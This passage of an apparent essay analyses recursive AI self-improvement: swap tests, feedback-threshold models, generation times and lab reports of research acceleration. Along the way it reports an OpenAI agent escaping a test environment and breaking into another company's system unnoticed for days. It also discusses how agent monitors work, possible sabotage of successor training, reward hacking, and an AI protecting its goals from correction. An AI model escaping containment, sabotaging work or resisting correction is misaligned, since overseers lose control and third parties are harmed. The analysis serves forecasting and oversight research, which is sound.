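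Three of the four proper swap tests favoured the later improver, and the fourth gave mixed results. In a test of MetaRSI, for instance, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of a system, and the updated one added 7.2 to an identical copy. Most of the other studies that claimed a better improver reported a related comparison, such as a run with the improver frozen, and the results nearly always favoured the proposed method.

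Chen, Zhu and Zheng also calculate how much apparent progress can come from luck. Suppose a loop tests 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts any change that beats the current best score. If the errors in the scores are independent, the loop will accept 4.2 changes on average, and its recorded score will rise each time. AIDE² accepted seven of the 99 rewrites it tested. That count alone is weak evidence of progress, and the final agent's results on outside benchmarks matter more. The comparison is rough because AIDE² reused the same tasks, so its errors are not independent.

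One weakness of the audit is that an AI assistant proposed the first set of codes, and no person checked most of them individually. In a random sample of 30 studies, a human coder working independently disagreed with the assistant on 177 items, and a third reader sided with the human on 174. The assistant credited too many studies with fully separate evaluation tasks, but it also missed some that had evaluated their systems at several points along the way. Among the RSI studies in the checked sample, only 45% used evaluation tasks untouched by selection, and 14% had independently evaluated reruns. The count of four swap tests is more reliable because a separate coder examined all of the improver comparisons.

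The remaining improvers may still be better than their predecessors, because most of the studies couldn't show either way. For example, the audit, which stopped collecting papers on 17 October 2026, didn't count the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* as a swap test because the task agent had moved along with the meta agent. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November includes the result for the meta agent alone, which answers that objection.

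### When gains outweigh rising difficulty

Even a better improver may not sustain progress, because the problems may get harder faster than the improver gets better. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) models this balance for a whole research system, which can include people.

Let x stand for AI's research capability. It is a logarithmic measure that rises as the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks falls. The speed of progress is

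dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ.

Here r is the baseline productivity of research, f(x) describes how productive further work is at the current level, and Φ is the boost from using AI in the research. Three quantities determine what happens when x rises:

- **σ, the rate at which progress gets harder.** A small rise δ in x lowers f(x) by a proportion of about σδ.
- **a, the recursive gain.** The same rise could increase research productivity by a proportion of about aδ if all of the benefit reached later work.
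- **χ, operational closure.** This is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system.

Leave aside delays for a moment and hold r constant. After a rise of δ, the speed of progress changes by a proportion of about

χaδ − σδ = (χa − σ)δ.

Progress speeds up if χa is greater than σ. Dividing one by the other gives Burtsev's recursive reproduction number:

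R = χa/σ.

The name recalls the reproduction number of a disease, which is the average number of new cases each case causes. The effects of a small improvement grow over successive development cycles if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 2 and σ = 0.8. If 30% of the potential gain survives (χ = 0.3), R = 0.3 × 2 / 0.8 = 0.75. If half survives, R = 0.5 × 2 / 0.8 = 1.25. A rise of 0.01 in x makes further work 0.8% less productive and could make it 2% more productive through AI. The actual boost is 0.6% at χ = 0.3, which is less than the loss, and 1% at χ = 0.5, which is more. The boost equals the loss at χ = 0.4.

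The baseline r doesn't appear in R, so in the basic model a laboratory that hires more researchers or buys more computers makes faster progress without getting closer to the threshold. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may look like one improving in the ordinary way.

Feedback still speeds up progress when R is below the threshold of 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R never reaches 1, yet feedback shortens the time to a capability milestone from 24 years to a little over 21.

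### Why operational closure isn't autonomy

Despite its name, operational closure measures how much of the potential gain reaches the next model, not whether people are involved. Suppose the two values of χ in the example come from two laboratories. In the first, engineers review every change, but they work quickly and know which changes will combine well, so half of the potential gain reaches the next model. The second has no reviewers, and its agents produce changes that often fail their tests or interfere with one another, so only 30% of the gain gets through. The first laboratory is above the threshold and the second is below it, even though only the second is fully automated.

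χ could also fall as the AI becomes more productive, because a review team that copes with ten changes a day may become a bottleneck at a thousand. Whether removing people raises χ depends on whether they were losing good changes or catching bad ones.

People also affect the delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and its return as better research through a successor. However fast the research itself goes, a gain can't feed back before the successor exists, so the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most R in each period τ. As research speeds up, the growth rate approaches a ceiling of

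ln R / τ.

With R = 1.25 and a delay of six months, the ceiling is about 0.45 per year, so the effect takes at least 19 months to double. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that time. Extra researchers can raise the ceiling only if they shorten the delay or increase R.

Amplification may not last. As a field uses up the improvements available to its current methods, σ rises and R eventually falls below 1 again, unless a new architecture or training method makes further improvements possible. Burtsev therefore expects that self-amplification could come in episodes.

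The reproduction number R also depends on what counts as the system. Suppose that each of two laboratories has an internal R of 0.6 and gains another 0.5 from the other's published work. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they have an R of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so by this standard the pair would be improving itself recursively.

### An estimate of the current strength of feedback

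Cunningham and colleagues reach a closely related threshold through economics. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level, let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves, and let C be AI capability. Acceleration sustains itself if

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) > 1.

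The first term is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The second term is the indirect effect through AI, where better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds more algorithms. If the first term were 0.4, the second would have to be more than 0.6 for the sum to exceed 1.

As long as the first term is below 1, the condition can take the form

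ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) > 1,

which has the same structure as Burtsev's ratio. The feedback through AI is on top, where he has χa, and the increasing difficulty of research is underneath, where he has σ.

Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition as a product of three factors. The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because they estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. The second is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models. They estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. The third is how much one more point on the index raises the productivity of AI research. For the product to exceed 1, that increase must be at least about 15%.

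They estimate from the speedups engineers report that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That puts the loop at roughly 60% of the strength needed to cross the threshold. They also find signs that the loop is getting stronger, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

The estimate is very rough, as they acknowledge. The 9% is based on engineers' own reports of their productivity. If research effort is now more than tripling each year without faster progress in algorithms, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation also leaves out revenue from better AI, which pays for more computing power and creates another, slower feedback loop.

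Crossing the threshold might still lead only to a spurt. If training a model involves two steps of equal cost and AI improves only one of them, the total cost cannot fall by more than half, however good the AI becomes at that step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify. The availability of good tests, which determines what kind of loop developers can build, therefore also affects which parts of AI development can become recursive.

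The mode of improvement could also affect the threshold. In *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI*, strawberry-calm predicts that introspective improvement would have less delay, because the thinking and the changes to it happen in the same place. It might also find easy gains that human researchers have never had access to. But its results might not transfer to other models, or even to other copies of the same one. In Burtsev's terms, these effects would mean a shorter τ, a lower σ and a lower χ, which would not all move the threshold in the same direction. Nobody has measured these effects, because no system has yet improved itself through privileged access.

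### The eight combinations

Treating loop, mode and recursion as yes-or-no questions gives eight combinations. In the table, a loop is closed if no outside information enters it. A system is introspective, by the weaker standard, if it works on its own answers, weights or learning strategy without a separate improver. Agents that edit copies of their code by ordinary programming count as external. A system is recursive if it passes the structural test.

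| Closed? | Introspective? | Recursive? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Agents using the success-story algorithm, which changed their own learning strategies and kept the changes that outside rewards supported |
| No | Yes | No | A model that revises its answers while experimenters use the correct answers to decide when it should stop |
| No | No | Yes | Hyperagents |
| No | No | No | The main run of AIDE², in which the improver never changed |
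| Yes | Yes | No | A model that rereads and corrects its own answer without feedback |
| Yes | No | No | Copies of a model that criticise one another's answers without feedback |
| Yes | No | Yes | Disputed: R-Zero and AlphaGo Zero |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None known |

Six combinations have reasonably clear examples. Whether the disputed one has any depends on how widely one draws the system's boundary. R-Zero is an example if a model that produces better training targets counts as a better improver, and AlphaGo Zero is one only if the rules of Go also count as part of the system.

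The two doubtful rows are the ones where the loop is both closed and recursive. Such loops must be possible for strawberry-calm's claim that loop structure is orthogonal to RSI to hold. The original grid doesn't show that they are possible, because neither of its closed RSI examples clearly involves recursion.

Such loops are possible in principle, however. A sealed program could search for a proof that some rewrite of its own theorem prover would run faster, install the rewrite, and use the faster prover to look for the next one. No outside information would enter, the program would be working on itself, and each gain would help it find the next. So a closed loop can be recursive, and strawberry-calm is right if "orthogonal" means logically independent.

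The claim is much weaker as a description of working systems. A closed loop has only its own judgement of whether a new improver is better than the old one. In a recursive loop, a wrong judgement can damage the improver that makes all later changes, whereas in an ordinary loop it spoils one change. R-Zero's accuracy rose for four rounds and later declined, as one would expect if the model's mistakes were entering its own training data. Mathematics and games are the most likely exceptions, because a fixed checker or set of rules can catch errors without new facts about the world.

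The claim also depends on what "closed" means. Closing a loop to human review can move it towards or away from self-amplification, depending on how χ changes. In the engineering sense, the two are not independent even in principle, because a process that does not use its results cannot favour a better improver over a worse one.

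## What the distinctions imply for forecasts and oversight

*Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* predicts ten differences between introspective and external improvement, none of which has been tested yet. Each prediction depends on at least one of the three criteria in the post's definition: identity, privileged access and method.

The post marks four of the ten as most important. They concern monitoring, generalisation from other research, the continuity of the transition, and transfer between models.

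### Whether people can monitor the process

In external improvement, AIs exchange information through channels that people can monitor, such as API calls (requests from one program to another). According to the post, introspective improvement would probably offer fewer of these channels. This follows mainly from identity, since nothing has to pass between the improver and the target when they are the same system. Privileged access would make monitoring even harder, because outsiders can record a network's activations without being able to interpret them. But a model that improved its reasoning in a readable chain of thought would still be easy to monitor.

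*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports figures that Anthropic published on how it monitors its own agents. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that the agents made in August 2026. A monitor that checks actions before agents carry them out had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. External channels let a company monitor its agents on this scale, but other programs do nearly all of the monitoring.

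People can also notice a problem late. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company's system. No one discovered this for several days.

A commenter on the post doubted that the two modes differ much in this respect, citing AI 2027, a fictional scenario of rapid progress. In it, AIs doing research think and remember in a form that people struggle to read, so their work is hard to monitor even though it is largely external. How readable an AI's thinking is may therefore matter more than whether it is working on itself.

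Researchers could test the prediction by planting harmful changes both in a model that alters its own processing and in a group of agents that exchange code. The prediction would be wrong if monitors with equal time and tools caught as many of the changes in the model as in the group.

### Whether training in other sciences carries over

External improvement uses the same methods as research on drugs or particle physics. Developers could therefore train AIs in those fields and hope, based only on this similarity in methods, that the AIs' abilities and propensities, such as honesty about disappointing results, carry over to AI research.

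Some evidence suggests that abilities carry over between research tasks. AIDE²'s final agent did well on a weather-forecasting task unlike those used to select it, and hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards were better at improving a grader of mathematics solutions. But all these tasks take place on a computer, so they provide little evidence about transfer from laboratory science.

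They also provide little evidence about propensities, which matter more for oversight. An AI could behave well when studying drugs but badly when designing training data for its successor, because only the second job gives it an obvious way to influence its successor's goals. Researchers could test for this by giving agents closely matched tasks, only some of which would affect a future model. If agents with a good record elsewhere cut corners or sabotaged work more often on the tasks that would affect a future model, developers couldn't rely on training in other fields to make agents behave well on them.

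Introspection has no similar source of training, because drug discovery doesn't require a model to read its own activations. The skill can also be narrow. The models that Tang and colleagues trained to report some of their neurons couldn't report neurons left out of the training.

### Whether the transition is gradual

The post predicts that AIs will take the lead in external research gradually, because the method lets them take over the workflow one task at a time. It also predicts that introspective improvement might begin more suddenly, which depends on privileged access being of little use below some level and very useful above it.

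Anthropic estimates that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026) gives about 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise happened over the next five months.

That looks sudden, perhaps partly because the index counts only tasks above a certain level of automation. Suppose "leading" meant doing more than half of a task, and AI's contribution to every task rose from 45% to 55%. The share of tasks led by AI would jump from zero to 100%, although AI was doing only slightly more of the work. More than 90% of the work that Anthropic measured in August involved at least collaboration with AI, which fits a handover in stages.

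Even a gradual transition can escape notice, so it gives overseers more time only if someone measures it promptly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened.

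The evidence on introspection so far looks more like a slow rise than a sudden start. More capable models generally detected injected concepts better, but still unreliably. Introspective improvement could also develop from external research. In AI 2027, one AI studies interpretability until it understands its own cognition, then builds its successor. If that happened in stages, both transitions could be gradual.

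The external half of the prediction would be wrong if a single new model took a laboratory from almost no fully autonomous research to mostly autonomous research. A slow, measurable rise in the gains from privileged access would be evidence against the other half.

### Whether improvements transfer

External research produces code, data and written results that other models and laboratories can use. The post suggests that introspective improvements might not transfer between models, or even between instances of one model, mainly because they depend on privileged access. For example, a trick that relies on how one network represents its own uncertainty may be useless in another.

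The claim about instances is too broad, because copies of a model have the same weights. If introspection led to a change in the weights, developers could copy that change to every instance. Only a change to a model's activations or context stays within one instance, though a harness can save the context.

Anthropic's secrecy is indirect evidence that external improvements transfer. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, the company redacted much of the evidence. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. Both concerns make sense only if the methods would be useful elsewhere.

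There is no comparable evidence for introspective improvements. The prediction would fail if a model found an improvement by introspection and described it, and models from other families gained just as much by following the description.

If improvements transfer easily between models, slowing one laboratory achieves less, but safety methods can spread too. If improvements stay within one model, its developer may gain a larger lead, and overseers may have to work out new checks for each model.

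### The other six predictions

| Prediction | Criterion | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Latency:** introspective improvement has less delay | Identity | Self-correction can happen within one answer, but external harness edits can also take seconds | External loops that are just as fast for the same gain |
| **Parallelisation:** external improvement benefits more from extra AIs | Method | Agents can run separate experiments, though they may duplicate work | Instances that improve introspectively and easily combine their gains |
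| **Diminishing returns:** introspection has more easy gains left | Privileged access | None | Introspective gains that soon run out |
| **Historical precedent:** safeguards for human research suit external improvement | Method | Anthropic plans to monitor both human and AI insiders | Safeguards that stop human saboteurs but not AI ones |
| **Verification:** established checks work better for external improvement | Method and privileged access | Outside tests can judge the results of either mode | Equally reliable checks on introspective changes |
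| **Representations:** external improvement uses concepts that people understand | Method, through a gradual transition | No direct evidence | AI researchers whose working concepts people can't interpret |

Verification is already a problem for external improvement. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that verification is the real gap to close before systems can be autonomous. Peer review provides a standard for checking research, but people may not have time to apply it to everything AIs produce.

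Most of the reassuring predictions about external improvement would become less reliable if AIs developed ways of doing research that people couldn't follow, even if those AIs never gained privileged access to themselves.

### Lermen's argument about takeoff

Lermen makes a stronger claim about speed: RSI in the narrow sense would very probably lead to a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The argument has three parts:

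1. The AI understands its own workings, so it can identify what limits it and change that directly.
2. The change improves the same process that will look for the next change.
3. Feedback is fast, so the gains compound quickly.

Automated researchers don't understand the networks they work on, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially and thinks either route leads to loss of human control by default.

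The first part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because understanding a system doesn't guarantee that one can improve it much. Computer scientists completely understand the standard methods of sorting a list, and have proved a limit on how fast any method based on comparing items can be. An AI with a perfect description of itself might similarly discover that it was close to the limits of its architecture, or that it needed data it didn't have.

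The two kinds of self-improvement also overlap in speed. Automated research includes harness edits that take seconds as well as training runs that take months. An AI that understood itself might work out a better architecture in an hour but then need a long training run to use it.

### Whether self-understanding preserves goals

Lermen also argues that an AI capable of narrow RSI would probably understand how its preferences are encoded, which could make them easier to preserve. Automated researchers, by contrast, would have to solve the alignment problem for successors they don't understand, and each generation might drift further from the original goals. A new generation might also learn to exploit training environments designed by its less capable predecessor.

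To preserve a preference, an AI would have to find it in a network and predict how it would affect a more capable mind. Suppose an AI wants people to be healthy, and its concept of health comes from today's medicine. If it became able to redesign human biology, the same stored preference could lead it to make recommendations that the earlier AI would have rejected.

Faster improvement also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose that each generation of automated research has a 98% chance of preserving the original goals, independently of the others. After 20 generations, the chance that the goals have survived is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. An AI that understood itself might have a 99.9% chance of preserving its goals through each change, but after 1,000 changes the chance that they had survived would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show that self-understanding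 makes the goals more likely to survive only if it reduces the error rate by a larger factor than it increases the number of changes.

The calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If research is slower, people may be able to test each generation and undo some of the drift. An AI could do the same for itself if it recognised the drift as a mistake.

There is little evidence about drift in practice. Reward hacking became less common over the rewrites in AIDE², contrary to what Lermen fears. But those rewrites changed a harness around a fixed model, and people chose the tasks, so the experiment didn't test a new model in an environment its predecessor designed.

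Preserving an AI's goals is desirable only if the goals are good. An AI that could protect its goals from accidental change might also be able to protect a harmful goal from people trying to correct it. For overseers, an AI that keeps the wrong goals could be worse than one whose goals drift but can still be corrected.

### Why the time around the loop matters

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how fast feedback has to be for the most extreme kind of growth. Many models of RSI use an equation of the form

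dA/dt = kAʳ,

where A is AI capability, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly capability affects the rate of progress. If r is greater than 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord calls this singular growth.

The equation treats every small gain as feeding back immediately. In reality, each gain takes time to go around the loop. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes, which Ord calls the generation time. The time needed for infinitely many rounds is

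t∞ = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

Ord proves that growth in this model has a vertical asymptote if and only if both this sum is finite and capability increases without limit as the rounds continue. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds happen before t∞, and capability exceeds every finite level before then.

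Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes half a year, the second a quarter of a year, the third an eighth, and so on. Infinitely many rounds then fit into one year, so capability goes to infinity by the end of the year even if each round adds just one point.

If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no asymptote, however large the gain in each round. An asymptote requires generation time to fall fast enough that the total is finite.

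Ord doesn't expect any AI to reach infinite capability. The mathematical model would stop matching reality before then, and he thinks a minimum generation time is a likely reason. If each generation improves capability by a fixed percentage, growth can accelerate while generations get shorter, then settle into a faster exponential once they reach their minimum length. Later it would level off as capability approached some other limit.

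Progress without an asymptote can still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, ten years' worth of advances would arrive every year.

### Loops with and without training runs

Ord's examples of generation times range from decades for a new chipmaking technology to months for better pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. Automation could shorten training runs considerably, but probably not to almost nothing. A loop that needs a new training run for each generation is therefore unlikely to produce singular growth.

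Shorter runs could still make a large difference. Suppose that each generation is 10% more capable than the last. If a generation takes 90 days, capability rises by about 47% in a year. If it takes ten days, capability rises more than 30-fold. (These figures are invented.)

Loops inside inference (running a trained model) can be much faster. An agent can redesign its harness in seconds. But Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. The same is probably true of introspective improvement that changes only a model's activations or context. Inference also takes some time for every token, so even these loops have a minimum duration.

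Lermen's case for a fast takeoff would be stronger if a loop could run almost as fast as inference and also change whatever was limiting the model, such as its weights or architecture. SEAL is a small step in that direction because it tests each weight change in under a minute, but its gains mostly ended after two rounds. Low latency alone therefore isn't enough to make introspective improvement explosive.

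Generation time also affects how long people have to check each model. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report generation time, especially for pretraining and later training on tasks with verifiable answers.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct control on 30 November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now bars it from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a ban of 60 to 90 days that could be extended.

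Such a rule would set a minimum generation time for the loops it covers. With a 60-day wait, gains from new models could feed back at most about six times a year, even if research and training took no time. The rule would limit how often gains could feed back, but not their size. It also wouldn't cover an older model that kept rewriting its harness, or a model that improved itself while running, unless the rule's wording were broader than Freedom Bunker's summary suggests.

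The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that the plan depends too much on the regulator and would let established companies write the rules. A company that waited alone would also lose ground to its competitors. Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What laboratories report

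The main figures laboratories have published about AI's share of their research measure external improvement under human direction. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May 2026. Engineers directed and reviewed that code. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

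Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how that increase in code would affect research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of his models imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This is his own view, and others at METR disagree with it.

The 26% figure for AI-led research covers more than programming. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. Claude investigated how people had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. At the "leads" level, AI does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Because a Claude model rated Claude's contribution, bias in its ratings could affect the result.

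OpenAI's September 2026 claim to have an automated "research intern" belongs in the same category, because the system does research tasks under human direction and OpenAI made the assessment itself.

None of these figures measures recursion. A laboratory could use an unchanging assistant for ten years, with the assistant writing 80% of the code and leading 26% of the research throughout. The laboratory might progress faster than it would without the assistant, but the assistant would never become a better researcher.

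### Newer evidence of acceleration

Measures of the pace of progress are more relevant to recursion, because they can show whether successors are improving faster. As of September 2026, Anthropic had not reported a sustained doubling of that pace. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a factor of at least 1.5.

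METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI, although people still controlled the research.

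Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration but considered this very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's independent assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but such reports are weak evidence because it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind, as METR (2026) noted in a review published in May.

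Ord points out that the same progress can be linear on one reasonable measure of capability and exponential on another. So if an index starts rising twice as fast, that doesn't mean every useful ability is improving twice as fast.

If METR is right about the cause, earlier models are helping Anthropic produce later ones. The laboratory as a whole would then pass the structural test for recursion. That wouldn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration, because a single large improvement in AI assistance could also double the pace once. A swap test, in which an older and a newer Claude each developed a successor from the same unfinished model, would measure the feedback directly.

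Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for a doubling in the pace of progress. Zinner explains that the policy compares one year's progress with what two years would bring at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to accelerate progress further. Because of that last condition, the announcement is closer to a claim about recursion than any of the figures for code or AI-led research are.

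However, Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. These statements are compatible, since a forecast about future models can hold even if a current model falls short. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

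In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the change came earlier and that models from July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they hadn't.

Forecasts of fully autonomous self-improvement still differ widely. Anthropic's Jack Clark had expected AI systems able to build themselves by the end of 2028 but now considers 2027 more likely, according to Vlădescu. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to develop self-improving AI, told Schlak in July that he saw about a 10% chance within two years and a 50% chance within five. Yang is unsure whether it will happen, because people still have to choose what to improve and AI is poor at judging its own results.

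Better planning and verification could remove those obstacles without giving a model any privileged access to itself. A forecaster could therefore expect fully automated AI research soon and still doubt that introspective improvement will follow.
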